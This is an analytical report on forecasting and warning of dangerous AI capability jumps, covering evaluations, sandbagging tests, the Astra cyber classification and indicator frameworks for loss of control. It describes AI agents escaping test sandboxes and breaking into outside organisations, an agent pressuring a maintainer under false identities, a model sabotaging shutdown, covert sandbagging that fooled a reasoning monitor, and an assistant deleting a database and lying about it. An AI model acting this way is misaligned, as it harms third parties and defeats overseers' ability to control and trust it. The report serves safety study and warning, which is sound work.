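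Howe trained 45 tiny models on an artificial language. Thirty differed only in their random starting point, and all of them learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The other 15 could not learn it, ten because their training text had no repetition and five because they had too few layers. These 15 models let Howe count false alarms, which most research on early-warning signs in training had not done.

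The alarm went off when the precursor reached a fixed strength. Its median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the run, and it gave no false alarms in the blocked models. An alarm based on training loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction errors, ranked the models equally well by when they would learn induction. But its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. When Howe fixed the precursor rule in advance and applied it to two new set-ups, the predicted range contained the event in 19 of 20 runs.

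Then Howe designed a language in which the precursor was useful for something other than induction. The alarm went off in all ten blocked models. Its likelihood ratio was about 1, because the precursor formed whether or not induction followed. Requiring copying behaviour to rise at the same time as the precursor removed all ten false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The fixed lead also failed when Howe changed how fast the models learned. A proportional rule worked better. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 10,000 would predict induction at about step 11,900. This rule held in all five runs of another blind test.

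These are good results for a very small experiment. One author ran it on a single consumer graphics card, most of the models had two layers, and the ability already had a known precursor. In larger public models, the precursor formed first, but there were too few checkpoints to test the timing of individual runs. The repaired alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

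Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor and that a laboratory trains only one copy of its largest model. Nobody can yet watch for the component that will let a model break into networks, for example. A laboratory could still borrow the practice of testing its alarms on models it has deliberately prevented from learning the relevant ability.

### Getting the model's best performance

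Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, or train it further on the task. This matters because a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had a poor prompt.

Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that a checkpoint has a dangerous ability, and their tests never detect an ability that isn't there. If the tests would detect a real ability 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability to 9%. If weak elicitation means they would detect it only half the time, a negative result lowers the probability only to 33%.

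Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so models often fail tests of dangerous capabilities by refusing questions they might be able to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, gives two scores for each of four biology tests, one based on the model's actual responses and one that counts refusals as correct.

| Biology test | Score as answered | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
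|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Counting refusals as correct is deliberately pessimistic, and it changed the outcome of the hands-on knowledge test. Of the 60 questions, Astra in effect answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got six wrong. It would still have scored 86% if OpenAI had excluded the refusals. For its most dangerous biology tests, the company also uses a version of the model trained to help with any request.

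Weak elicitation usually becomes apparent when an unchanged model scores higher, as GPT-5.5 did when AISI removed its token limit. A laboratory that sees such rises should assume there are more to find. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on capability because better prompts, longer runs or further training could raise them.

### Saturated and flawed tests

When models get nearly everything right on a test, as they did on AISI's longest cyber tasks, the test is saturated and no longer useful for detecting a jump. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, even when OpenAI set its reasoning to the minimum.

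Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled an older one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. It also retired the two tests it had used for the lower "High" level of cyber capability, because models were already scoring near the maximum on them.

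Other tests have errors that only a capable model reveals. In one, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had inferred from a label left in the test software that exactly one would bind. OpenAI retired that test too. Staff can spot saturation when scores bunch near the top, but they may never find an error like this one unless they read the transcripts.

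### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 past coding tasks from its own staff and searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. These signs appeared in 9.6% of tasks with Astra and 2.8% with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found much higher rates of such awareness in its own tests of a nearly finished Astra. The model showed it in 41% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

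A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because it can lead the model to behave better but cannot give it a new skill. The model could, however, hide a skill by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

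OpenAI told Astra to underperform in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that Astra sandbagged on its real tests. Its very high cyber scores also make it unlikely that it was trying to hide its hacking ability. The finding matters more for reassuring results, such as Astra's scores below the Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current biological design tests. Staff might suspect sandbagging if a model does much worse on a test than on similar everyday work, or if a little extra training raises its score far more than expected.

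### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

A laboratory might test a model on thousands of requests, and the public then sends it billions. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one such answer. Over a million requests, the chance is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate from the small number to the large one. They did not just record whether the model gave a harmful answer to each request. They also measured how likely it was to give one, which can be above zero even when it refuses almost every time. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests, and found that it followed a power law:

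−log p(n) = k × n^(−d)

Here p(n) is the probability for roughly the most dangerous of n requests, and k and d are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. If the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in 10^4 tries, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10^3, the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the law, it falls by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase in n, to 2.25 and then to 1.69, so the worst of 100,000 requests would get a harmful answer about 2% of the time.

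When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, their forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the tests spanned at most three orders of magnitude, well short of real use. The method also assumes that the public's requests resemble the test requests. That assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal, so the forecasts are probably better for accidents than for determined misuse.

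Jones and colleagues studied harmful answers and choices, but the same reasoning applies to rare successes at a difficult task. A model that succeeds at an attack once in a thousand attempts may still be useful to a patient attacker, but a laboratory that runs each test five times would probably record the model as unable to do it.

### Use inside the company before final testing

Staff may put a model to work before they know how dangerous it is. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) mentions that OpenAI announced on a Sunday that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems. The company did not raise the possibility of Critical cyber capability until the following Friday. OpenAI may have been running cyber tests throughout, but the model was already doing difficult work when the result came in.

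In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they improve. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had tools. It widened the monitoring after agents running on models other than Astra reached outside systems during an evaluation, and on 7 August extended it to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

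When a laboratory tests too late, the first sign of a dangerous ability may be an incident, or an employee noticing that the model has done something unexpected. OpenAI now requires models of Astra's class to pass behavioural tests before general use as coding agents within the company. This catches some problems earlier, but testing a checkpoint still requires running it, so the test environment needs to be secure enough for whatever abilities the model turns out to have.

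### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

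On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on tests from the previous few days and expert judgement, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It decided to treat the model as possibly Critical while it gathered more evidence. It immediately tightened its security and stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard.

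The extra evidence came from harder, newer tests. On the new version of ExploitBench, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI's experts also had up to 64 copies of it work together to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without suggesting any ideas.

Astra built a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, so a browser test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

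OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. In independent tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The system card includes this, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary from the same day, leaves it out.

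Under Bayes' rule, the evidence could still support the decision. Suppose OpenAI's staff began with a 30% probability that Astra was Critical, or odds of 3 to 7. They might judge the new benchmark result three times as likely if Astra was Critical than if it was not, the expert-led attacks five times as likely, and Irregular's failure to breach fully hardened targets only 0.4 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds by these three ratios gives 18 to 7, or a probability of 72%. These figures are invented, and the first two results overlap, so multiplying them overstates the probability somewhat.

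More tests would not have fully settled the disagreement, because part of it is about what the terms mean. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and Irregular's definition of a fully hardened target may be stricter than OpenAI's. OpenAI chose the interpretation that required more precautions, which seems right when wrongly calling a model safe could do far more damage than wrongly calling it dangerous.

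OpenAI acted before it had proof, but with little margin. On 7 August it had to stop some internal work with Astra that still fell short of the security a Critical model would need. An alarm set further below the Critical threshold would have prompted a security upgrade before Astra might already have crossed that threshold.

### When high scores meet a real laboratory

The attacks in OpenAI's expert-led tests were close to what a real attacker would do. Its tests for helping a novice with a biological weapon mostly ask questions about laboratory work, and a model that answers them well might still be little help to a novice doing that work. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it passed three of the four thresholds, but calls this classification a precaution that laboratory studies could overturn.

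*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

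The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

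Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and a novice may not recognize the errors.

Few people in either group completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them, whereas they had expected AI to take longer than it did to match virologists on a test.

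Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such trials should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be worrying, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By that standard the trial's results are fairly reassuring, since they are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase in success. They are much less reassuring for someone who would worry about a twofold increase.

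The result is also weak evidence of what a determined group with some training could do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the steps separately, and simplified some of them. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models are also now more than a year old.

Trials take months, and a new model can arrive before the results for the previous one are ready. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how a model's benchmark scores relate to how much it helps people, then estimating that help for each new model from its scores. New trials would be needed mainly when the estimate was worryingly high. But this method requires many trials on models of different strengths, and a trial as small as this one provides only one very uncertain data point.

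## Building and reading a list of indicators

A test measures what one model can do on one set of tasks. Someone judging whether a jump is coming also has to consider break-ins, staff rumours, criminals' advertisements and results from rival laboratories, and most of this evidence is ambiguous when it arrives. An indicator list sets out in advance which signs to look for and what each would mean.

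American intelligence agencies began writing lists of indicators in about 1948 to warn of a Soviet attack. Grabo explains that a country preparing for war must take certain steps first and will probably take many others, so analysts can work out beforehand what those steps are. Intelligence services call this method Indications and Warning.

### How the method works

Later manuals turned the practice into a fixed procedure. *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018), from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association, adapts the procedure to computer attacks. The steps below draw on INSA and Grabo. They use an invented example in which a health ministry fears that criminals with little hacking skill will use AI to shut down several hospitals at once.

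1. Describe the scenario. INSA recommends at least two versions for each threat, the most likely and the most dangerous. In the likely version, a gang rents a commercial model and gets round its safeguards. In the dangerous one, thieves copy a stronger model and run it with no safeguards.
2. List the steps that must come first. Some model must be able to carry out a whole break-in, criminals must be able to run it without refusals, and the cost must be within their budget.
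3. Turn each step into something observable. "Models get better at hacking" is too vague to check. "A model completes a full simulated network attack in half its attempts" can be checked.
4. Assign collection. INSA wants every indicator to have at least one person or organisation watching for it, and a rule for how fast they must report it. Some reports can take up to 24 hours, and others justify waking somebody up.
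5. Set warning levels, so that everyone knows which indications, alone or together, raise the alarm.
6. Tie each level to a response and rehearse it. The ministry decides who tells the hospitals, who can order them to disconnect equipment, and on what evidence.
7. Review the list as capabilities and defences change.

Organisations often neglect their response to warnings. More than a fifth of the people INSA surveyed didn't know how long their organisation took to respond to a warning of an attack.

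Grabo's analysts drew their indicators from logic and long precedent, from what they knew of the adversary's military doctrine, and from its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo rates behaviour in a crisis as highly as knowledge of doctrine, and prefers crises that ended in war because nobody could then doubt that the preparations had been real. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led analysts to refine their lists in several ways.

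The agencies also tried sorting indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range groups, but mostly gave up. Some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, so a sign that normally meant an invasion was days away appeared more than three months before it. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days. A list of AI indicators with fixed lead times would probably have the same problem whenever the pace of progress changed.

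Grabo writes that collectors in the field tend to lock indicator lists in a safe, and that analysts at headquarters seldom look at them. She thinks writing the list may be the most useful part, because it forces specialists to work through exactly what an adversary would have to do.

### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator can be observed, appears early enough to leave time for a response, and is much more likely to appear if the threat is real than if it isn't. These qualities tend to conflict. For example, the order to attack is the strongest sign of an attack, but analysts seldom see it in time. They can easily see a new factory years ahead, but it is weak evidence because it is consistent with almost any plan.

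Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains intelligence analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event. This definition covers only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator, how often the indicator would appear if the threat were real, determines what analysts can learn from not seeing it.

Suppose indicator A would appear 90% of the time if the threat were real and 60% of the time if it were not, and indicator B would appear 30% and 3% of the time. Seeing A multiplies the odds that the threat is real by 1.5, and seeing B multiplies them by 10. Not seeing A multiplies the odds by 0.25 (10% divided by 40%), and not seeing B multiplies them by about 0.7. A list needs both kinds of indicator, because A's absence is stronger evidence against the threat and B's presence is stronger evidence for it.

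Failing to see an indicator is usually weak evidence that it is absent, because analysts see so little of what happens. Grabo estimates that even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and that analysts with good collection will see a still smaller fraction. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent missiles, tanks and thousands of troops to Cuba, and no rumour of the preparations at home reached the West. Grabo would still keep an indicator that collectors will probably miss, since they may get lucky.

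INSA tells analysts to discard indicators that would probably appear in several scenarios. It also seems to tell them to discard indicators that would appear in only one, which is presumably a mistake, since those indicators distinguish one scenario from another.

### Combining several indications

Grabo warns that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will." One reason is that if a list has 40 items and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, at least one will appear in 87% of ordinary months. Analysts therefore have to judge how much each item matters as well as count how many have appeared.

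Suppose an official gives odds of 1 to 9 that a laboratory has a model able to break into well-defended networks unaided. Three indications then arrive. Staff report that the model passed a hard network test, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The laboratory restricts its own employees' access to the model, with a ratio of 2. Software companies issue more urgent fixes than usual, with a ratio of 1.2. If the three are independent, Bayes' rule gives

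1/9 × 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2/9

which is a probability of 44%.

But the laboratory may have restricted access because of the same test result that staff were talking about, so the official has to estimate how often the two signs would appear together. If both would appear 35% of the time when the model has the ability and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the pair multiplies the odds by 3.5 rather than 6. The odds are then 4.2 to 9, a probability of 32%.

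Counting ticks would give three out of three in both cases. The ratios are also guesses, and modest changes to them affect the result. Independent ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1, for example, would give 25%. A range such as "25% to 45%" probably reflects this uncertainty better than any single figure.

Grabo's favourite tool is a chronology, in which analysts enter every possible indication under the date it happened rather than the date they heard of it. They include rumours, marked as such, and important actions by their own side that might explain what they are seeing. The chronology can reveal that seemingly unrelated actions began in the same week. She found that few offices kept one, mainly because it takes so much work.

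### A list for loss of control

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, applied the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper covers cases where a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. It draws on four closed meetings held between April and October 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts, as well as on interviews with researchers and engineers and two simulated crises.

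They chose seven indicators:

- Scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users and working with other AI systems to gain access or escape controls.
- Deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs.
- Self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition, such as reaching forbidden networks or obtaining extra permissions.
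- Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that looked right in training and does harm elsewhere.
- Model and behaviour drift, a gradual weakening of safe behaviour after release.

The framework then sorts what people have observed into levels. Its text refers to five levels, but its table has six because it starts at zero. "Production" means real use rather than testing.

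| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on one indicator, or isolated production incidents |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across production incidents, two or more indicators in the same system, or indications becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
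| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

This gives engineers and officials a common vocabulary and separates behaviour people fear from behaviour they have seen. But the table doesn't name a response for any level, so it doesn't reach the sixth step of the method. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues planned to publish practical measures later.

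Some indicators are also much stronger evidence than others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure code as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. But people write insecure code too, and AI would presumably do so whether or not anyone was about to lose control of it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They also cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. This behaviour is more specific to loss of control, though clearer instructions reduced it in some models.

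### The incidents of July and August 2026

Five months after IST published its framework, several agents acted outside the roles their testers had given them. In July, OpenAI was running cyber security evaluations in an environment designed to be cut off from the internet. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the models used a flaw in another company's software to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for secret information that would help them in the evaluation.

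Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. It later described the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during misconfigured tests. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) names them as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

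On 4 August, AISI reported similar trouble in its own cyber evaluation. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions online in 10 of the 122 runs. One agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for ordinary products, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers had switched off some safeguards. AISI found no resulting harm. When it noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

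IST's table gives each of these incidents at least two possible levels, depending on which criterion decides.

| Incident | Indicators that fit | Level by setting | Level by other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Unauthorised resource acquisition, and manipulation if the agents worked together to gain access | 1 | 3, or 4 if a break-in counts as measurable harm |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Unauthorised resource acquisition | 1 | 3, or 4 if a break-in counts as measurable harm |
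| AISI's agent and the software project | Deception, manipulation, attempted unauthorised resource acquisition | 1 | 4, for three indicators in one case |

The main difficulty is that the table separates tests from real incidents, when a run can be both. OpenAI believed the Hugging Face agents were in a controlled evaluation, but they were in Hugging Face's production systems. A sensible rule would classify a run by what it reached rather than by what the testers intended. Under that rule, the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic count as production incidents, so Level 1 no longer fits them.

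The wording of Level 4 causes more trouble because the table separates several conditions with semicolons and doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all of them or only one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They find deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, which also involved concealment and harm. If one condition is enough, the world reached Level 4 in 2025 because of an incident they call seemingly minor. If a case must meet every condition, an agent could do enormous damage once and remain below Level 4, because the incidents must also be widespread.

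In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), one of the framework's writers offers a simpler test based on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may be losing that ability at Level 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all regained control, so Level 3 is the most defensible score by this test if the break-ins count as production incidents. IST itself took no position on the current level in February.

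A single number still doesn't distinguish an agent that nobody noticed for days from one that its operators isolated within an hour. The second Eurasia Review article proposes judging each operation by whether the responsible people can prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions in the time available. OpenAI failed that test in July because the break-in was over before it noticed anything unusual. AISI did much better at containment, though its agents had already reached outsiders.

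Later disclosures are also hard to score. On 9 October Anthropic described further unauthorised actions by its models, several of them during ordinary use rather than tests, with minimal impact. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The scripts are evidence of some kind, but the table has no obvious place for near misses.

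### What the incidents indicate

Many security specialists took the break-ins as evidence of carelessness rather than a jump in hacking ability. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, reports that they blame the companies for failing to take basic precautions, whereas AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to make systems pursue what their developers intend. The essay takes a middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem.

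Part of this disagreement disappears once people say which threat they mean, because the same incident can have a different likelihood ratio for each threat. Suppose a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had a 40% chance of happening this year if AI hacking ability had jumped, and a 20% chance if it had not and laboratories were merely careless. The ratio would be 2. Now suppose it had a 40% chance if capable agents tend to break rules to get a good score, and only a 4% chance if they don't, since carelessness would explain how agents could get out but not why they did. That ratio would be 10. On these invented figures, the incident is weak evidence of a jump in ability but strong evidence that capable agents tend to break rules.

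The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic and Meta to review their own testing, and that both found breaches they had not known about. The incidents therefore appeared in the news as a sudden cluster, but a chronology by date of occurrence, as Grabo recommends, would have spread some of them over the preceding months. The breaches at different companies may still be fairly independent evidence of a common problem, but the timing of the announcements is not evidence that the problem had suddenly become worse.

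### An illustrative list for a cyber jump

The table below illustrates a list of indicators for the hospital scenario, using invented thresholds. It mostly covers what systems can do and who can use them, whereas IST's list covers how they behave.

| Indicator | Who would see it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A half-trained model beats the cyber score predicted for the finished one | The laboratory's testers | Run the full cyber tests now and tell a government tester within 24 hours |
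| A model completes a full simulated network attack in five of ten attempts | AISI or another outside tester | The laboratory restricts internal use, and hospitals bring forward software updates |
| A model exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software without expert hints | Laboratory staff and the software's maker | Tell the maker at once and delay release until a fix is available |
| An agent under test reaches an outside system | The laboratory's network monitors and the outside organisation | Stop the run, isolate the machines and tell the organisation affected |
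| A freely downloadable model matches a restricted model's cyber scores | Independent testers | Assume criminals have the ability and spend on defences rather than access controls |
| The usual time between a software fix and the first attack on unpatched systems halves within three months | Security firms and national cyber agencies | Shorten hospitals' deadlines for installing fixes |
| Unskilled criminals buy working AI-run break-ins | Police and security firms | Put hospitals on emergency footing |

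The early indicators leave more time to act but are weaker evidence, so the responses to them are modest. INSA similarly suggests starting with closer monitoring and taking stronger measures as a scenario develops. The first two rows may concern the same model, so an official should not multiply their ratios as if they were independent. Faster attacks on unpatched systems might mean only that criminals have become better organised.

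A list of only alarming indicators can push the estimate upward. The ministry should also include evidence that would lower it, such as models repeatedly failing against fully protected networks, or a year in which AI-assisted attacks succeed no more often than ordinary ones.

A biological version of the list would need different observers, including companies that make DNA to order. It would probably have fewer visible steps, because someone making a virus has no reason to advertise to strangers, as criminals selling hacking services do.

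### Whether the method carries over from war

The method has moved to new fields before. Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, proposed it to NATO governments that were unhappy with responding to cyber attacks only after they happened. Even in intelligence, where the method began, the National Intelligence University (2024) found surprisingly little agreement among US agencies on what warning is, and no underlying theory of how to do it. RAND observed that the agencies had made little effort to check whether their structured analytic techniques, which include indicator lists, improve analysis.

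Indicator lists are also harder to apply to AI, partly because there is no opponent whose preparations analysts can watch. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen surprises since the start of the Second World War, covers two kinds that have no single hostile planner. These are system shocks, such as the collapse of a state or a financial panic, and slow transformations, such as an industrial revolution, whose scale people fail to grasp until some event exposes it. But the training aid recommends regular checks of warning indicators mainly for sudden hostile action. For system shocks, it suggests auditing a system's weak points and looking for possible triggers. For AI, this would mean paying as much attention to hospitals' defences as to models' scores.

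Defenders of the transfer can also point out that AI developers make preparations. Large models need chips, electricity and months of training, and people who want to misuse a model must first get access to it. INSA treats a cyber threat as a combination of capability, intent and vulnerability, and a change in any of the three alters the risk. An analyst can therefore track capability and vulnerability without knowing anybody's intentions. Grabo had to presume that the adversary was trying to deceive her, a problem that doesn't arise when there is no enemy. But a similar problem arises if a model recognises tests and underperforms on them, or if a company would rather not publish a result.

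The lack of history is harder to answer. Nobody has seen a catastrophic capability jump, so nobody knows how often a given indicator would precede one or how often it would be a false alarm. AI analysts have two of Grabo's three sources of indicators, logic and some knowledge of how laboratories work, but no completed crisis to learn from. Cold War analysts had a similar gap, because the Soviet attack on the United States that they most feared never came. They learned from smaller events such as the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

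AI analysts could do the same with smaller jumps. Each time a model crosses a capability threshold, they can check which indicators had appeared beforehand and how often those indicators appeared for models that fell short. Near misses would add cases. The first Eurasia Review article argues for a common record of each near miss, covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. On 16 October three US agencies published a voluntary definition of a "control incident" that could help analysts decide which cases to include. It covers significant actions in which highly capable agents breach the limits of their task or of human oversight without anyone directing them to. Such a record would improve estimates for events like those of July, but it might be little help with a much more capable system that failed in a new way.

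Private companies also hold most of the best evidence. Cold War agencies used satellites and spies to collect information whether or not Moscow agreed, but only the laboratory's own testers would see the first indicator in the illustrative list above. Even if every indicator has someone watching it, as INSA requires, the list can still depend on one company's willingness to report.

Outsiders do see some of it. Hugging Face had evidence of the July break-in on its own systems, and a volunteer maintainer dealt directly with AISI's agent. Government testers with early access can check some claims for themselves. Outsiders like these are much better at spotting incidents than a rise in ability that has not yet caused one. An outside analyst needs test results from inside the laboratory to spot such a rise, preferably under an agreement that requires the company to report bad news and sets a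 deadline for doing so.

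## How forecasts and indicator-based warning compare

The health ministry's list of indicators sets out what staff should watch for and whom they should call, but not how likely an attack on hospitals is. A forecaster might put the chance at 9% by the end of next year, which would help the ministry set a budget but wouldn't help a collector decide where to look.

| | Forecast | Indicator-based warning |
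|---|---|---|
| Produces | A probability and a date for a defined event | A state of alert, and directions for collectors |
| Needs | A question with a clear answer, and a trend or similar past cases | A scenario, someone watching each item, and an agreed response |
| Typical failure | The trend breaks, or nobody asks about the event that matters | The threat takes a route nobody listed, or nobody reads the reports |
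| How to check it | Score many forecasts against what happened | Count misses and false alarms and measure lead time, which analysts seldom do |

A forecaster can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives the example of the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. American intelligence had expected a Soviet bomb, but not until years later.

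Their main example of an AI surprise shows how indicators can fail. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, because China's progress had been visible in publications, patents and commercial activity as it happened. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise partly on officials' infrequent contact with researchers. They also say China-watchers failed to imagine that engineers short of advanced chips might write software that got more out of the chips they had. Tracking only chip purchases would have missed this too.

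### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% earns one of two scores:

- The event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- The event doesn't happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so scores from different studies can be compared only if they are on the same scale. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) uses the doubled version.

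Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone thinks an event is 70% likely, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30 and saying 50% gives 0.25.

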